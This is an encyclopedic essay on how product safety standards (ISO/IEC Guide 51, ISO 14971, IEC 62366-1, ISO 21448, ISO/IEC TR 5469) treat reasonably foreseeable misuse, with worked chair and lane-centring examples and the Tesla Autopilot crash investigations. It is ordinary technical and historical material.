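# Foreseeable misuse in the safety analysis of AI systems

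## How product safety came to cover misuse, 1990 to 2019

A safety analysis is a structured study of how a product or system could injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers carry it out during design and revisit it as accident reports come in. It covers both the use the supplier intended and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is anything people will predictably do with a product that the supplier did not intend, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. By 2019, committees writing standards for household goods, machines and medical devices had settled most of the vocabulary and procedure, which lawmakers and developers have since applied to artificial intelligence (AI).

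Most of the vocabulary goes back to a short document called ISO/IEC Guide 51. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are federations of national standards bodies whose committees write technical standards. Guide 51 is mainly advice to those committees. A chair maker doesn't need to read it, because its content reaches the maker through the standard for chairs. Sometimes the content also reaches the maker through the law, since regulators in many fields make standards compulsory or accept them as a way of complying. This practice was already familiar when the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), was drafted.

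### The terms

ISO/IEC confirmed the third edition of *Safety aspects* (2014) in July 2025, and it is still current. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (some AI rules use a wider or narrower list). A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as boiling water. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, as when a toddler stands within reach of a saucepan of boiling water.

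Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether an event occurs that can cause harm (a toddler pulls the handle of a pan), and how far anyone can still avoid or limit the damage (a parent catches the pan). Some risk always remains, and residual risk is what is left after the supplier has taken measures to reduce it. Tolerable risk is the level accepted in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety then means only "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC advise writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as a promise of no risk at all.

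Even specialists find these distinctions confusing. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, gives the example of a software bug that causes a program to display the wrong medicine. The patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The shock is the harm, but the bug, the display and the medicine all fit the definition of a hazard. Johner suggests reserving the word either for the last link before the hazardous situation, which here is the wrong medicine, or for the device's own outward behaviour, which here is the wrong display. The two conventions lead to different answers only when the product's output is information, because wrong information hurts people through what somebody does with it. Much AI software produces information, so an analyst has to pick one convention and keep to it.

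ISO/IEC define intended use as use in line with the information that comes with the product or, if there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". They define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This definition applies whether or not the user is to blame. Someone who stands on a chair to reach something may be reckless, or may simply own no ladder. ISO/IEC tell suppliers to design for known behaviour even when the suppliers feel that customers use their products wrongly.

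In AI, a provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and has no single intended use. The European Union's AI Act also defines foreseeable misuse, and its definition adds interaction with other systems to human behaviour as a cause.

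### Three editions of one definition

Guide 51 has covered misuse from the start. In 1990 ISO/IEC described it as use under conditions or for purposes the supplier did not intend. Such use could be "induced by the design of the product" in combination with "common human behaviour", or could result from that behaviour alone. By this wording, if people step on a chair because its seat is flat, firm and about the height of a step, part of the cause lies with the designer. Committees were to bear misuse in mind while they identified hazards, evaluated risks and judged the level of safety required, but the procedure had no separate step for it.

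The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) dropped the reference to design and replaced "common" behaviour with "readily predictable" behaviour. On a plain reading, the new test is wider in one respect, because behaviour can be rare and still easy to predict. Few parents will ever see a child swallow a button battery, for example, but anyone who knows toddlers expects that some will try. The edition also made assessing misuse a numbered step that comes before listing hazards. This order matters because a designer who considers only the intended use when listing hazards will miss those that misuse creates. The same edition added harm to the environment to its definitions.

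The 2014 changes seem small by comparison. The drafters changed "may result" to "can result", probably to follow ISO's drafting rules, under which "may" grants permission and "can" expresses possibility. IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, still uses the older wording in its 2013 entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The drafters also removed the word "physical" from the definition of harm and added a note to the definition of misuse that lists the elderly, children and persons with disabilities among the users whose behaviour a supplier has to predict.

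The definition of intended use also changed, which changed what counted as misuse. In 1990 ISO/IEC included the supplier's publicity in the information that determines intended use, so an advertisement showing a decorator standing on a dining chair would have made standing an intended use of that chair. The 1999 edition mentions only information from the supplier, and the 2014 edition only information provided with the product. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, again includes promotional material and sales statements among the things that help determine intended use.

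### Predictable users

Each edition gave more attention to people who use products differently from a healthy adult. In 1990 the drafters wrote only that intended use and misuse "may require special attention" to the needs of the very young, the elderly and the disabled. By 2014 they had defined the "vulnerable consumer" as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or inability to obtain safety information. In *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014), ANSI, the American member of ISO, identified this focus as a main feature of the revision.

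The fullest case for calling such behaviour predictable concerns children, and it appears in a companion document on child safety, ISO/IEC Guide 50, *Safety aspects* (third edition, 2014). Children mature in a roughly regular sequence, and the ways they explore follow it. They put objects in their mouths mostly from birth to age three. From six months to about ten years they push fingers and limbs into openings, including electrical outlets. Between three and ten they test the limits of things by climbing and balancing. Only at around seven or eight can they judge a danger by thinking through its consequences. The guide also calls young children impulsive and unpredictable. This is largely consistent with the regular sequence, because it is easier to predict what a hundred thousand children will do with a chair over several years than what one child will do on a given afternoon.

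ISO/IEC also reject the word "misuse" for children's behaviour. They argue that climbing is normal childhood behaviour and that calling it misuse "can lead to inappropriate decision-making" about hazards. The objection applies to adults too, because the label makes it easier for a designer to treat the behaviour as someone else's problem.

The guides offer less argument about older people and people with disabilities. The reasoning has to rest on what a supplier already knows, which is that some buyers will have weak eyesight, an unsteady grip or trouble reading a leaflet, and that these limits affect how they handle the product. ISO/IEC require drafters to consider uses that are readily predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population", with particular care for products that vulnerable consumers use, whether or not the supplier intended them to. Labelling a product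 "for adults" therefore does not exclude children from the analysis.

### Five steps, worked on a chair

Clause 6.1 of the 2014 edition sets out the procedure in five steps. (The 1999 edition had six because it listed the judgement of whether a risk is tolerable as a separate step.) An analyst can apply all five to a plain wooden dining chair.

The designer first lists the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else the product may affect. For the chair, these are adults at a table, children, an older person who leans on the backrest to get up, and a baby on the floor beside it.

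The second step is to identify the intended use and assess the misuse. A dining chair is intended for one person at a time to sit on, but people also stand on it to reach a shelf, tip it onto its back legs and let children climb it. Any adult could list these misuses from memory, which is a fair working sense of "readily predictable". Someone might conceivably prop up a car with a chair, but a designer could reasonably leave that out.

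The third step is to identify the hazards at every stage from assembly to disposal. When someone sits on the chair, the main hazard is a joint that loosens over the years until the chair gives way. When someone stands on it, the main hazard is the height of the seat combined with body weight that can shift past the edge. The hazardous situation begins when the person steps up, and if the chair tips, the harm may be a broken wrist. A small child is more likely to suffer a head injury, because young children have large heads for their bodies and often land on them, as ISO/IEC point out in their child safety guide.

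In the fourth step the designer estimates the risk to each group of users and evaluates whether it is tolerable. Sitting involves enormous exposure, but a sound joint rarely fails and the fall is short. Standing happens far less often and ends worse. Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose 100,000 of these chairs are in use, people stand on each of them five times a year, a chair tips once in 10,000 such occasions, and half of the falls cause an injury:

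100,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 25 injuries a year.

The procedure calls for the designer to estimate severity as well as probability, and to do so for each user group, because twenty-five bruises might be tolerable when five broken hips among older owners are not. The designer can also compare the chair with similar products already on the market, though ISO/IEC warn that an absence of past incidents "does not necessarily imply a low risk".

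If the risk is too high, the last step is to reduce it until it is tolerable. The drafters prescribe an order for doing this: first inherently safe design, meaning a change to the product itself, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Suppose the designer sets the chair's legs wider apart, so that it tips only once in 40,000 occasions. About six injuries a year remain. A guard is hard to imagine on a dining chair, since adding a handrail would make it a different product. A label reading "do not stand on this chair" is cheap, but if it stops one act of standing in five, 20 injuries a year remain.

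The designer repeats the analysis after each change, because a measure against one risk can create another. Legs that splay far enough to steady a standing adult may trip people walking past. The child safety guide gives the more serious example of passenger airbags, which protect adults but can increase the risks for children.

How far to reduce a risk depends on what level of risk is tolerable, and ISO/IEC give no number for this. They base it on the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost. For example, a cast-iron base would nearly eliminate tipping but make a chair too heavy to move. The tolerable level is also meant to change over time. If a cheap new joint made chairs much steadier, a risk that was tolerable last year would need to be reassessed.

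### Why warnings come last

The order of measures predates the 2014 edition. The 1990 edition put built-in safety first, then protective means, then warnings. Warnings were for cases where nothing else could reasonably work, or to supplement the other measures. In 1999 ISO/IEC wrote that the order of priority "should" be design, protective devices, information. In 2014 it changed "should" to "shall", which in standards language turns a recommendation into a requirement.

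A measure built into the product is likely to go on working whatever the user does. According to ISO/IEC, experience has shown that even well-designed guards fail or people defeat them, and "information for use might not be followed". The child safety guide favors passive measures, which protect people who do nothing, over active ones, which work only if people act. A label, for example, does not protect a toddler who cannot read.

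Unnecessary warnings also make essential ones easier to ignore, a point ISO/IEC made in 1990 and repeated in 2014. Information is still useful, since users have a part to play in reducing risk, and a good warning describes the hazard, the harm and what follows from ignoring it. But ISO/IEC forbids using information as a substitute for design or guards that the supplier could have provided. Ranking information below design and guards makes particular sense for misuse, because the user is already doing something the instructions did not provide for.

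### Where the sector standards parted

Guide 51 leaves the detail to committees for each kind of product, and on misuse they went different ways.

ISO 12100 is the basic standard for machines, and its committee is revising the 2010 edition. A draft of the new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the definition of misuse, with "designer" in place of "supplier", but covers only harm to people, not to property or the environment. The revision was still under way in 2026, when Germany's standards institute listed a further draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), for comment until 14 September.

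The 2025 draft is most useful for its list of examples, which goes to the causes of misuse. Operators take the "path of least resistance". They are under pressure to keep the machine running, they lose concentration, and they grab at things by reflex when something goes wrong. ISO also direct designers to weigh the incentives for getting round a safeguard: it slows production, it is awkward to use, or it blocks a task somebody has to do. A worker who wedges a guard open does so on purpose, and a designer could have seen it coming. Deliberate acts are therefore squarely inside the analysis. Germany's commission for occupational safety in standards work goes so far as to equate the term with ordinary expectation: in KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, it is simply the use one should expect, as opposed to the use the manufacturer states. (The draft also mentions AI, but as a possible malfunction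 of the machine, through "unintended self-evolving behaviour", and so apart from misuse.)

ISO 14971 is the general risk management standard for medical devices. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), was the first edition to define reasonably foreseeable misuse. It uses Guide 51's definition, with "manufacturer" in place of "supplier", and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional."

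IEC 62366-1 covers usability, the design of displays, controls and instructions so that people can operate a device without mistakes. The standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), divides what users do into normal use and abnormal use. Normal use includes correct use and use error, which is an unintended slip or mistake by someone trying to use the device properly. Abnormal use is a "conscious, intentional act or intentional omission of an act" that violates normal use and is also "beyond any further reasonable means" of control through the user interface. Examples are recklessness, sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information. A manufacturer can use the standard's process to identify risks from abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. An amendment, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), replaced "intentional" with "deliberate" and added a diagram relating these categories to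 ISO 14971. The British Standards Institution's summary of the 2019 changes to ISO 14971, BSI's *ISO 14971 改版重點摘要* (2020), describes foreseeable misuse as consisting of use error and reasonably foreseeable abnormal use.

The table sorts four acts under the two standards. The last three examples come from the Johner Institute, which describes IEC 62366-1 as written for the "good user" and ISO 14971 as also covering the "bad user". A lancet is a small needle that draws a drop of blood for a test.

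| What the user does | Under ISO 14971 | Under IEC 62366-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions of a blood glucose meter | Intended use | Normal use (correct use) |
| Enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit by mistake | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Normal use (use error) |
| Shares a single-use lancet with relatives, against the instructions | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Abnormal use |
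| Takes a general-surgery scalpel to experimental neurosurgery | Misuse too unusual to foresee | Outside the process |

Many manufacturers use the usability standard to meet their duties on misuse. In *ISO 14971 Fundamentals*, Agarwal (2023) calls this a significant gap, because the usability standard leaves out deliberate acts that happen all the time. His example is surgical mesh. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned that surgeons were increasingly using mesh in breast surgery, although it had not cleared or approved any mesh product for that use. The surgeons meant no harm and were exercising professional judgement, but under ISO 14971 they were misusing the device. A manufacturer who tested only for slips and mistakes would have had no record of this misuse. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to document foreseeable misuse alongside the intended use and to analyse the risks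 of both. A supplier therefore needs the usability process for errors and a separate analysis for predictable deliberate misuse.

The IEC definition of abnormal use has a second condition, that no further reasonable change to the interface would control the risk. The Johner Institute finds this condition puzzling, but it sensibly prevents manufacturers from dismissing deliberate acts that a better interface would have prevented. In the FDA's 2016 guidance, abnormal use means abuse or sabotage, a narrower class than the IEC's, according to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*. A nurse who knowingly skips a safety instruction to save time could therefore fall outside usability testing under the IEC definition but inside it under the FDA's.

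These medical definitions leave open whether a criminal's use of a product can count as foreseeable misuse. CEN and CENELEC tried to settle the point in their 2021 paper. They limited the term to lawful use in good faith, deliberate or not, and called everything else abuse, which a manufacturer may disregard except in fields such as security. Their category of abuse combines acts a manufacturer could not anticipate with acts the user knows to be unlawful, though many unlawful acts are easy to predict. CEN and CENELEC offered the paper as possible input to a revision of Guide 51, but four years later ISO and IEC confirmed the 2014 text, which has no condition of lawfulness or good faith. Under that text, an unlawful use that a supplier can readily predict is still reasonably foreseeable misuse.

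## Methods for finding misuse scenarios in driver assistance, from 2011

In 2011 ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars. It adapts IEC 61508, which applies to every industry, and both standards deal with functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. The button won't work if its wire has come loose, so an engineer asks how each part might fail, how likely that is and what the rest of the machine would then do.

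A car that steers itself can be dangerous even when every part works. A lane-centring system films the road, finds the lane lines and steers between them. Its software can mistake a strip of fresh tar for a line, and low sun can wash out the real ones. In both cases the camera is working but has reached the limit of what it can do. Danger can also arise when the system steers well for an hour, the driver starts answering messages, and nobody is watching when the lane lines end.

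ISO wrote a second standard for these dangers because the older one, in the words of ISO (2022), "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and covers only faults that make the car depart from it. The full version of the second standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replaced a provisional version of the same title (2019). Engineers call both by their number, 21448.

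The provisional version covered driving automation at Levels 1 and 2, and the full standard goes up to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct mistakes. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, and the driver has to take over only when needed. From Level 4 up, the car doesn't need a human to take over. Misuse is a particular problem at Level 2 because drivers must supervise a system that nearly always works.

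In the 2019 edition, ISO defined the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from two sources, insufficiencies in the system and foreseeable misuse. The definition in the 2022 edition mentions only insufficiencies, but these now include a system's inability to prevent foreseeable misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects. A driver who falls asleep is still misusing the car, but if the car does not detect this, its maker has to analyse that as an insufficiency of the car.

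### Known and unknown scenarios

In ISO 21448, a scenario is a sequence of events on the road, and engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the four resulting areas. For a lane-centring system, a dry motorway with fresh paint is known and not hazardous, while worn lines at roadworks may be known and hazardous. The third area holds hazardous scenarios that the team has not thought of, and the fourth holds unknown scenarios that the system would handle safely, which need no work.

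The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas. Analysis and testing turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, and design changes or limits on use then make the known ones safe. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that the unknown hazardous area is unlikely to ever be empty, and whatever stays in it adds to the residual risk. "Unknown" means that the engineers have not thought of a scenario, so an unknown misuse can still be readily predictable if they did not look for it.

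A triggering condition is what sets off the danger in a scenario (the term in the 2019 edition was "triggering event"). In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The system's recognition was already poor, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that made it misread that particular sign.

### Direct misuse, indirect misuse and abuse

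The 2022 edition divides misuse into direct and indirect. Direct misuse can cause the car to behave dangerously. For instance, if a driver switches on a motorway system in town, the car may drive past a stop sign that it cannot recognise. Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour, but makes a danger harder to control or an accident worse. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep at Level 2 and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is driving itself.

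Indirect misuse causes harm only in combination with something else. ISO describes a Level 2 motorway system with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For an accident to happen, the driver has to be inattentive, something has to stop the camera from noticing, and something else has to make the car choose a wrong path. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car chooses a wrong path once in 1,000 hours, that drivers are inattentive a tenth of the time, and that the camera misses a fifth of this. If the three were independent, they would coincide once in 50,000 hours, but they probably aren't. Low sun can dazzle both the road camera and the one facing the driver, and a driver who has watched the car steer faultlessly for 900 hours may stop paying attention.

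Both editions exclude what ISO calls feature abuse. In 2019 ISO described it as "intentional alteration to the system operation", whereas the scope of the current standard excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". A separate note to the definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations and any use meant to cause harm.

On a plain reading, the newer exclusion is wider, since a driver can violate the intended use without altering anything. GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles* (2022), a catalogue entry that reproduces the scope of a draft, gives the example of a "substitute hand" that fools the sensor checking for hands on the wheel. The experts in the NHTSA report had already excluded such cases under the 2019 text, along with drivers who deliberately ignore a request to take over.

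The line between misuse and abuse depends heavily on the word "clearly". Many acts that ISO treats as misuse can be deliberate, such as switching the system on outside the conditions named in the manual. If every knowing breach of the manual were abuse, little misuse would be left to analyse at Level 2. It seems more sensible to reserve "abuse" for defeating a safeguard or intending harm, though the experts' second example doesn't fit that reading. Other bodies use the word differently. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) defines abuse as the use of a vehicle by a driver who is incapable of driving when needed. This would seem to include the sleeping driver, which ISO counts as misuse.

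The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Guide 51's test of readily predictable behaviour. Anyone who designs a sensor that repeatedly alerts drivers can predict that some will try to fool it, and under the draft machinery standard, designers are to consider this kind of incentive. ISO covers attacks on a vehicle's security in another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, but hanging a weight on a steering wheel is hardly a cyberattack, so a carmaker could follow both standards and never analyse it. The gap may last, because the scope listed for the next edition keeps the exclusion in the same words. ISO began studying a working draft of that edition on 3 July 2026.

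### Guidewords

An engineer can't work out from these categories which misuses to expect. The simplest way to find them is to borrow from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team applies a fixed list of words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than", to each function of the plant. For a cooling pipe, "no" means no flow and "more" means too much. The team then asks what would happen in each case.

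The same words work on the things a driver is supposed to do. Here are some results for a Level 2 lane-centring system on a motorway:

| What the driver should do | Guideword | What the driver does instead | Kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system on only on motorways | Other than | Switches it on in town | Direct |
| Watch the road | No | Reads a phone | Indirect |
| Steer when the car drifts | Late | Looks up and needs seconds to understand | Indirect |
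| Steer when the car drifts | More | Wrenches the wheel round | Indirect |

The last two drivers may be trying to use the car properly, and their actions would count as use error under the medical standards. ISO 21448 instead uses "misuse" for both honest mistakes and knowingly improper use.

An annex to the standard offers guidewords for human behaviour, which ISO took from a classification of human error that Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. They follow the steps of a driver's decision. The first step, recognition, has the guidewords "not understanding" and "false recognition". The second, judgement, covers a driver who sees the situation correctly but chooses badly. The third, action, has "slip/mistake", "intentional" and "unable". For example, a driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering belongs under recognition, and one who has fainted belongs under "unable".

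Guidewords make a team consider dull possibilities that it would skip in a free discussion, but they only work on actions the team has listed. If nobody has listed "stay in the driver's seat", the guidewords won't lead the team to consider a driver who climbs into the back.

### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is less prone to such omissions because the analyst works from a diagram of who controls what. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method and explained its theory in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a crash, and the hazards that could lead to them. In the diagram for a lane-centring car, the driver commands the software, the software commands the steering, and arrows in the opposite direction show the feedback that the driver and the software receive.

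Every command in the diagram is a control action. The analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to not give the command, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answer depends on the situation, since a steering correction that prevents a collision in one lane may cause one in another. An unsafe control action is a command combined with a situation in which it is dangerous. In the final step, the analyst looks for the causes of these unsafe control actions.

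Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out this analysis for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They included the driver's commands as well as the software's. One of the driver's commands was to resume steering, and applying the questions to it gives four cases: the driver never takes the wheel, grabs it when nothing is wrong, takes it too late, or lets go before the system has switched back on.

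Guidewords would have found most of these scenarios. STPA also searches for their causes by following the arrows in the control diagram back to the driver. For example, the driver may have let go of the steering wheel because a small icon changed colour and, at a glance, the system seemed to be on. The remedy is then a clearer signal, which the analyst can identify without deciding whether the driver was careless. Failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each component can break, has no obvious place for this driver's mistake.

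ISO 21448 recommends STPA for finding triggering conditions of all kinds and illustrates the method in an annex. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* ("Identification of triggering circumstances of SOTIF hazards through systems-theoretic process analysis", 2024) applies STPA to an autonomous vehicle to examine how well it suits this task.

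### One motorway, two hazards

The following example illustrates the steps. A car with a Level 2 lane-centring system is travelling at 120 km/h on a stretch of road where the lane lines have worn away. Lane-centring systems commonly respond to missing lines by following the vehicle in front. The left-hand column below starts from a misuse, and the right-hand column describes a hazard of normal operation, in which the driver follows every instruction in the manual.

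| Step | Misuse | Normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Guideword | "No", applied to the driver's task of watching the road | "Other than", applied to the system's task of following the lane |
| What goes wrong | The driver reads a phone | The system copies a vehicle that is leaving the lane |
| Triggering condition | Worn lines, and a vehicle ahead that drifts slowly onto the hard shoulder | Worn lines, and a vehicle ahead that swerves round debris |
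| Hazardous situation | The car drifts towards the shoulder with nobody ready to steer | The car swerves towards the next lane faster than an alert driver can react |
| Harm | The car hits someone standing beside a broken-down van | A side collision injures people in both cars |
| Countermeasure | A camera that follows the driver's eyes, with a warning and then a gradual stop | A check of the leading vehicle's path against fixed landmarks |

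Some rough figures show why the phone matters in the left-hand column. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.3 metres a second, it reaches the edge of the lane after three seconds, having travelled 100 metres. A driver who is watching the road has time to steer back, but if the driver reads for six seconds, half the car will be on the shoulder.

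The check against landmarks that Becker and colleagues proposed in their 2020 report would help in both columns, because a system that no longer copies a drifting vehicle is also less dangerous to the driver with the phone. This agrees with the general order of risk reduction, which puts design first. The camera is still worth having because other triggering conditions will remain unfixed.

The camera that monitors the driver also has to be analysed. Sunglasses may prevent it from seeing the driver's eyes, which would be a new triggering condition. If it issues too many false warnings, drivers have a motive to tape over it, and the misuse then becomes feature abuse, which is outside the standard's scope. It seems odd to stop the analysis there, because the designer created part of that motive.

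Foreseeable inattention can also raise the safety rating of an ordinary fault. ISO 26262 gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most care. The level depends on the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and how well somebody could control it. In 2018, Becker and colleagues rated five hazards of lane centring. The ratings ranged from B to D when the design ensured that a Level 2 driver stayed engaged. When the design allowed foreseeable misuse and the driver might disengage, all five hazards were rated D, the same as for a car with no driver. Misuse is therefore a concern for functional safety as well, and the newer standard lists it under both.

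### Testing with drivers

Engineers can identify a late takeover through analysis on paper, but to establish how late drivers will be, they have to test people on tracks, on the road or in simulators. Simulators are particularly suitable for studying misuse because a driver can doze off or look at a phone without danger to anyone.

Patel and Jung (2025), in *Simulation-based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, describe a simulator test for foreseeable misuse. They cite the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as a reason for the work. Their simulator doesn't move and consists of a gaming steering wheel and pedals connected to driving software. They used the guidewords from the ISO annex to derive a scenario in which the lane markings disappear while the car is changing lanes on a motorway. The driver may recognise the situation wrongly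 or misjudge it, and so take over late or steer too much or too little.

In the test, the driver sees and hears a warning at 6.04 seconds. If the driver has not responded by 7.96 seconds, the system asks them to take over. If the driver still does nothing, the system should keep the car in its lane and stop at the roadside. Ten yes-or-no questions record what happened, including whether the car left its lane (the hazard) and whether the driver kept the situation under control.

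Patel and Jung count any takeover that comes 1.77 seconds or more after the request as foreseeable misuse. A fixed limit makes the test easy to score, but it also counts slow responses as misuse. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) points out that drivers may do other things during highly automated driving. A driver who was reading, with the system's permission, and needs three seconds to look up and understand the road is using the system as the supplier intended. ISO's definition of a driver who is ready to take over allows a time "appropriate for the defined non-driving occupation". Under that definition, a late takeover may show that the request came too late.

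Road tests are better than simulation at revealing scenarios that nobody had imagined, but which scenarios they reveal depends on chance. The experts in the NHTSA report use the two methods together. Once a road test has produced a new kind of scenario, engineers can simulate many variations of it. However, test drivers usually know that someone is observing them, so they may misuse the system less than they would alone.

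### How many scenarios the methods find

The 2020 report by Becker and colleagues gives the fullest published count. They analysed a made-up but typical Level 3 motorway system. They used HAZOP and STPA to find hazards, then STPA, known sensor limits and the ISO guidewords to find what could trigger them. They also drew up 210 variables describing roads, weather and traffic to prompt ideas, many of them from the US database of fatal crashes. They found four hazards for the whole vehicle and 81 possible triggering events, 59 from limits of the system and 22 from what the report's summary calls foreseeable misuse. The report also lists 126 possible countermeasures.

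Only ten of the 22 events are things drivers do or fail to do. Four of these concern recognition, three concern judgement and three concern action. The other 12 are weaknesses in how the car interacts with the driver, such as handing back control whether or not the driver is paying attention. None of the events involves a driver deliberately defeating a safeguard, presumably because the experts had ruled out abuse, although "intentional" is one of the guidewords.

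The system has nine kinds of algorithm, which the team could examine one at a time. For the lane-finding algorithm alone, they listed seven events, including mistaking skid marks for lines and an exit for the continuation of the lane. They used only three headings for drivers, but a single entry, such as a driver who does not understand how the system works, can cover a great many situations on the road. The more detailed list for the system therefore does not show that machines cause most of the danger.

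These numbers also don't show which method works best, because in both NHTSA studies the team pooled what the methods produced. The 2018 study merged the findings of HAZOP and STPA into its five hazards, then derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from STPA and failure mode effects analysis together. A fair comparison would give separate teams the same car and one method each, then check their lists against what drivers did. The 2020 study involved no simulation or testing, so its ten driver events remain predictions.

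### Parts that learn

Much of the software that recognises lanes, vehicles and drowsy faces now learns from examples. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) presents a method for analysing errors in such software. According to the paper, ISO 26262 does not adequately cover the shortcomings of AI components, while ISO 21448 expressly includes them. The method does not cover foreseeable misuse. Most work on learned components likewise examines whether the machine perceives correctly, and leaves user behaviour to other research.

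Outside the car industry, the main document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements of its own. It includes foreseeable misuse in risk assessment, as IEC 61508 does, but adds no method for finding it. It concentrates on AI in protective functions and gives no method for AI used in inherently safe design or in information for users.

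Its main contribution is to classify AI components by what they do and by how well engineers can show that they are safe. Usage level A1 covers AI that can make decisions in a safety-related system while the system runs. Level A2 covers AI that is used in the running system but cannot make decisions, such as a diagnostic aid. Levels B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI used only during development. Level C covers AI with an indirect effect on a safety function, and level D covers AI that engineers have isolated so that it has no effect.

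A second scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report came out. A driver-monitoring camera that can slow the car by itself would probably be at level A1. If it uses deep learning, it is likely to fall into Class II or III, and in Class III there would be no recognised way to show that it is safe enough.

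One way to address the problem is to avoid relying on the learned part alone. Egawa and Mariani describe three arrangements from a draft of the report. An ordinary, simpler function can serve as a back-up, a supervisor can keep the AI's actions within safe limits, or several AI components can vote. For the camera, the back-up might be a sensor in the steering wheel. This back-up works less well against a driver who wants to defeat it, because someone willing to tape over the camera may also hang a weight on the wheel.

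A follow-on project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this kind of advice into requirements. In December 2024 ISO published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers a vehicle's AI elements and errors in their output that could make the vehicle behave dangerously.

Safeguards that learn from examples are hard to train against dangerous misuse because it is rare in most recordings of people driving. TR 5469 warns that a model will be wrong where its training data leaves out important cases, and that adding more everyday examples can steer it away from behaviour that is rare but real. If a camera is trained on ordinary commutes, its data will include thousands of hours of drivers looking at the road and very few of drivers asleep with their sunglasses on. Its makers have to collect those cases deliberately, and they can use the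 list of misuse scenarios to decide which ones to look for.

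## Tesla Autopilot as a test of foreseeable misuse, 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. He was using Autopilot, which combines Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he still had to watch the road. In the 37 minutes Autopilot had been on, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

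The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. In its 2017 report on the crash, the board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation. It also blamed the design of Autopilot, which let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long stretches and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. The board advised Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged.

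By 2020 the other five carmakers had replied to the NTSB, but Tesla had not. That year the NTSB reported on two more deaths. In Mountain View, California, a Model X had steered itself into a concrete divider while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. In Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 had hit a crossing truck, much as the car in Williston had. The NTSB criticised Tesla's monitoring of the driver in the first case and, in the second, its failure to limit where Autopilot could operate.

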